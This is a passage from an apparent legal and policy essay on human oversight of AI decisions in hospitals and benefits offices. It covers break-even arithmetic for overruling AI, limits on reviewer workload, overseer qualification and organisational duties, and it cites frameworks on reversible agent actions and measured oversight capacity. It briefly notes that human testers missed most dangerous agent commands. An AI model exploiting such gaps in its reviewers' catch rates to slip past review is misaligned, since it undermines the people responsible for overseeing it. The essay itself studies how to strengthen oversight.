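The break-even formula suggests that both sides are partly right. Overruling the system helps when it corrects more errors than it introduces, whatever the doctor's accuracy when working alone. Suppose a system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and a doctor working alone would be wrong in 100. If the doctor overrules the system only when it has plainly read the wrong patient's scan, and this corrects 4 errors and introduces 1, the total falls to 17. A duty always to defer would forbid those corrections. But a doctor who overruled the system at every disagreement would probably do much more harm than good. A sensible duty would include guidance for doctors on which grounds for overruling have worked in practice.

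If a disagreement remains, Berz suggests sending serious cases to a second doctor or explaining both views to the patient. She also wants doctors to record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. These records would help courts and show hospitals which kinds of override are usually right. They might also ease the pressure on doctors from jurors who blame them for disagreeing with a machine.

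### A limit on workload

A common professional standard requires overseers to do what an ordinary qualified person could do in the time available. If a proper check takes 5 minutes, one reviewer can complete 96 in an eight-hour day. Requiring reviewers to check every file properly therefore limits how many files the office can assign. The standard should require a reviewer who reaches the limit to pass on the remaining files as unreviewed, and should count this as competent work, as it does a referral. A reviewer who approved another 104 files to meet the quota would falsely assure families that those files had been properly checked.

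The standard is much less useful when no one can judge the outputs, because no one can then put a usable figure on the burden of checking them, as Htin pointed out. The overseer can still be asked to check the inputs, keep to uses the provider has tested, and report results that conflict with other evidence. An overseer's signature would be misleading if it implied more than this.

### No qualified overseer

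If a lack of ability only excuses overseers from blame, a sufficiently advanced system would excuse all of them. Requiring ability before someone can act as an overseer would instead disqualify everyone, so approvals would not count as human review and the office could not use the system for any decision that legally requires it.

The condition would have to depend on the system as well as the person. A reviewer who catches 75% of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects 3% of its correct outputs reduces the total number of mistakes when the AI is wrong 4% of the time, but increases it when the AI is wrong 1% of the time. The office would have to raise the pass mark as the system improved, and might eventually run out of people who could meet it. It would then be tempted to lower the mark to keep the system running. It would do better to narrow the role, so that a person qualifies to verify payslips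 but not to approve predictions of fraud.

### No deployment on the strength of human review alone

Under an organisational duty, the office would have to show that the system was safe enough given what its reviewers could catch. It could not answer every doubt by saying that a person checks the results. For outputs that nobody can judge, the evidence would have to come from trials, independent testing and the results of past decisions. The office could also limit what the system may do, add automated checks and make mistakes reversible. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends that agents show which files an action will change and let developers undo it, so that people do not have to catch every problem in advance. A benefits office could rely on reversal less than a software company can, because an eviction is harder to undo than a file deletion.

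*The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes that companies measure how much oversight their staff can provide and refuse to deploy agents that need more. It expresses both quantities as entropy, a measure of how varied something is, and requires the overseers' variety to be at least as great as the agents'. A benefits office would probably struggle to calculate either figure, but it could apply the same rule to minutes per file, catch rates and false-alarm rates, which it can measure.

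The duty need not prevent the use of a better system. If careful trials show that an AI system makes a fifth as many errors as doctors do, refusing to use it because no doctor can check it would harm patients. Human review can still be useful. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its testers missed most of the dangerous commands. That advice makes sense if the reviewer has a few important decisions to consider, but much less sense if those decisions come after 50 routine requests.

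Courts could also give organisations a reason to measure. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had not carried out legally required noise assessments, so the English Court of Appeal judged a worker's evidence about the noise more favourably. Berz suggests extending this approach to missing records of AI-assisted decisions. If the law required the benefits office to test its reviewers and the office had never done so, a court could judge the family's evidence more favourably too.
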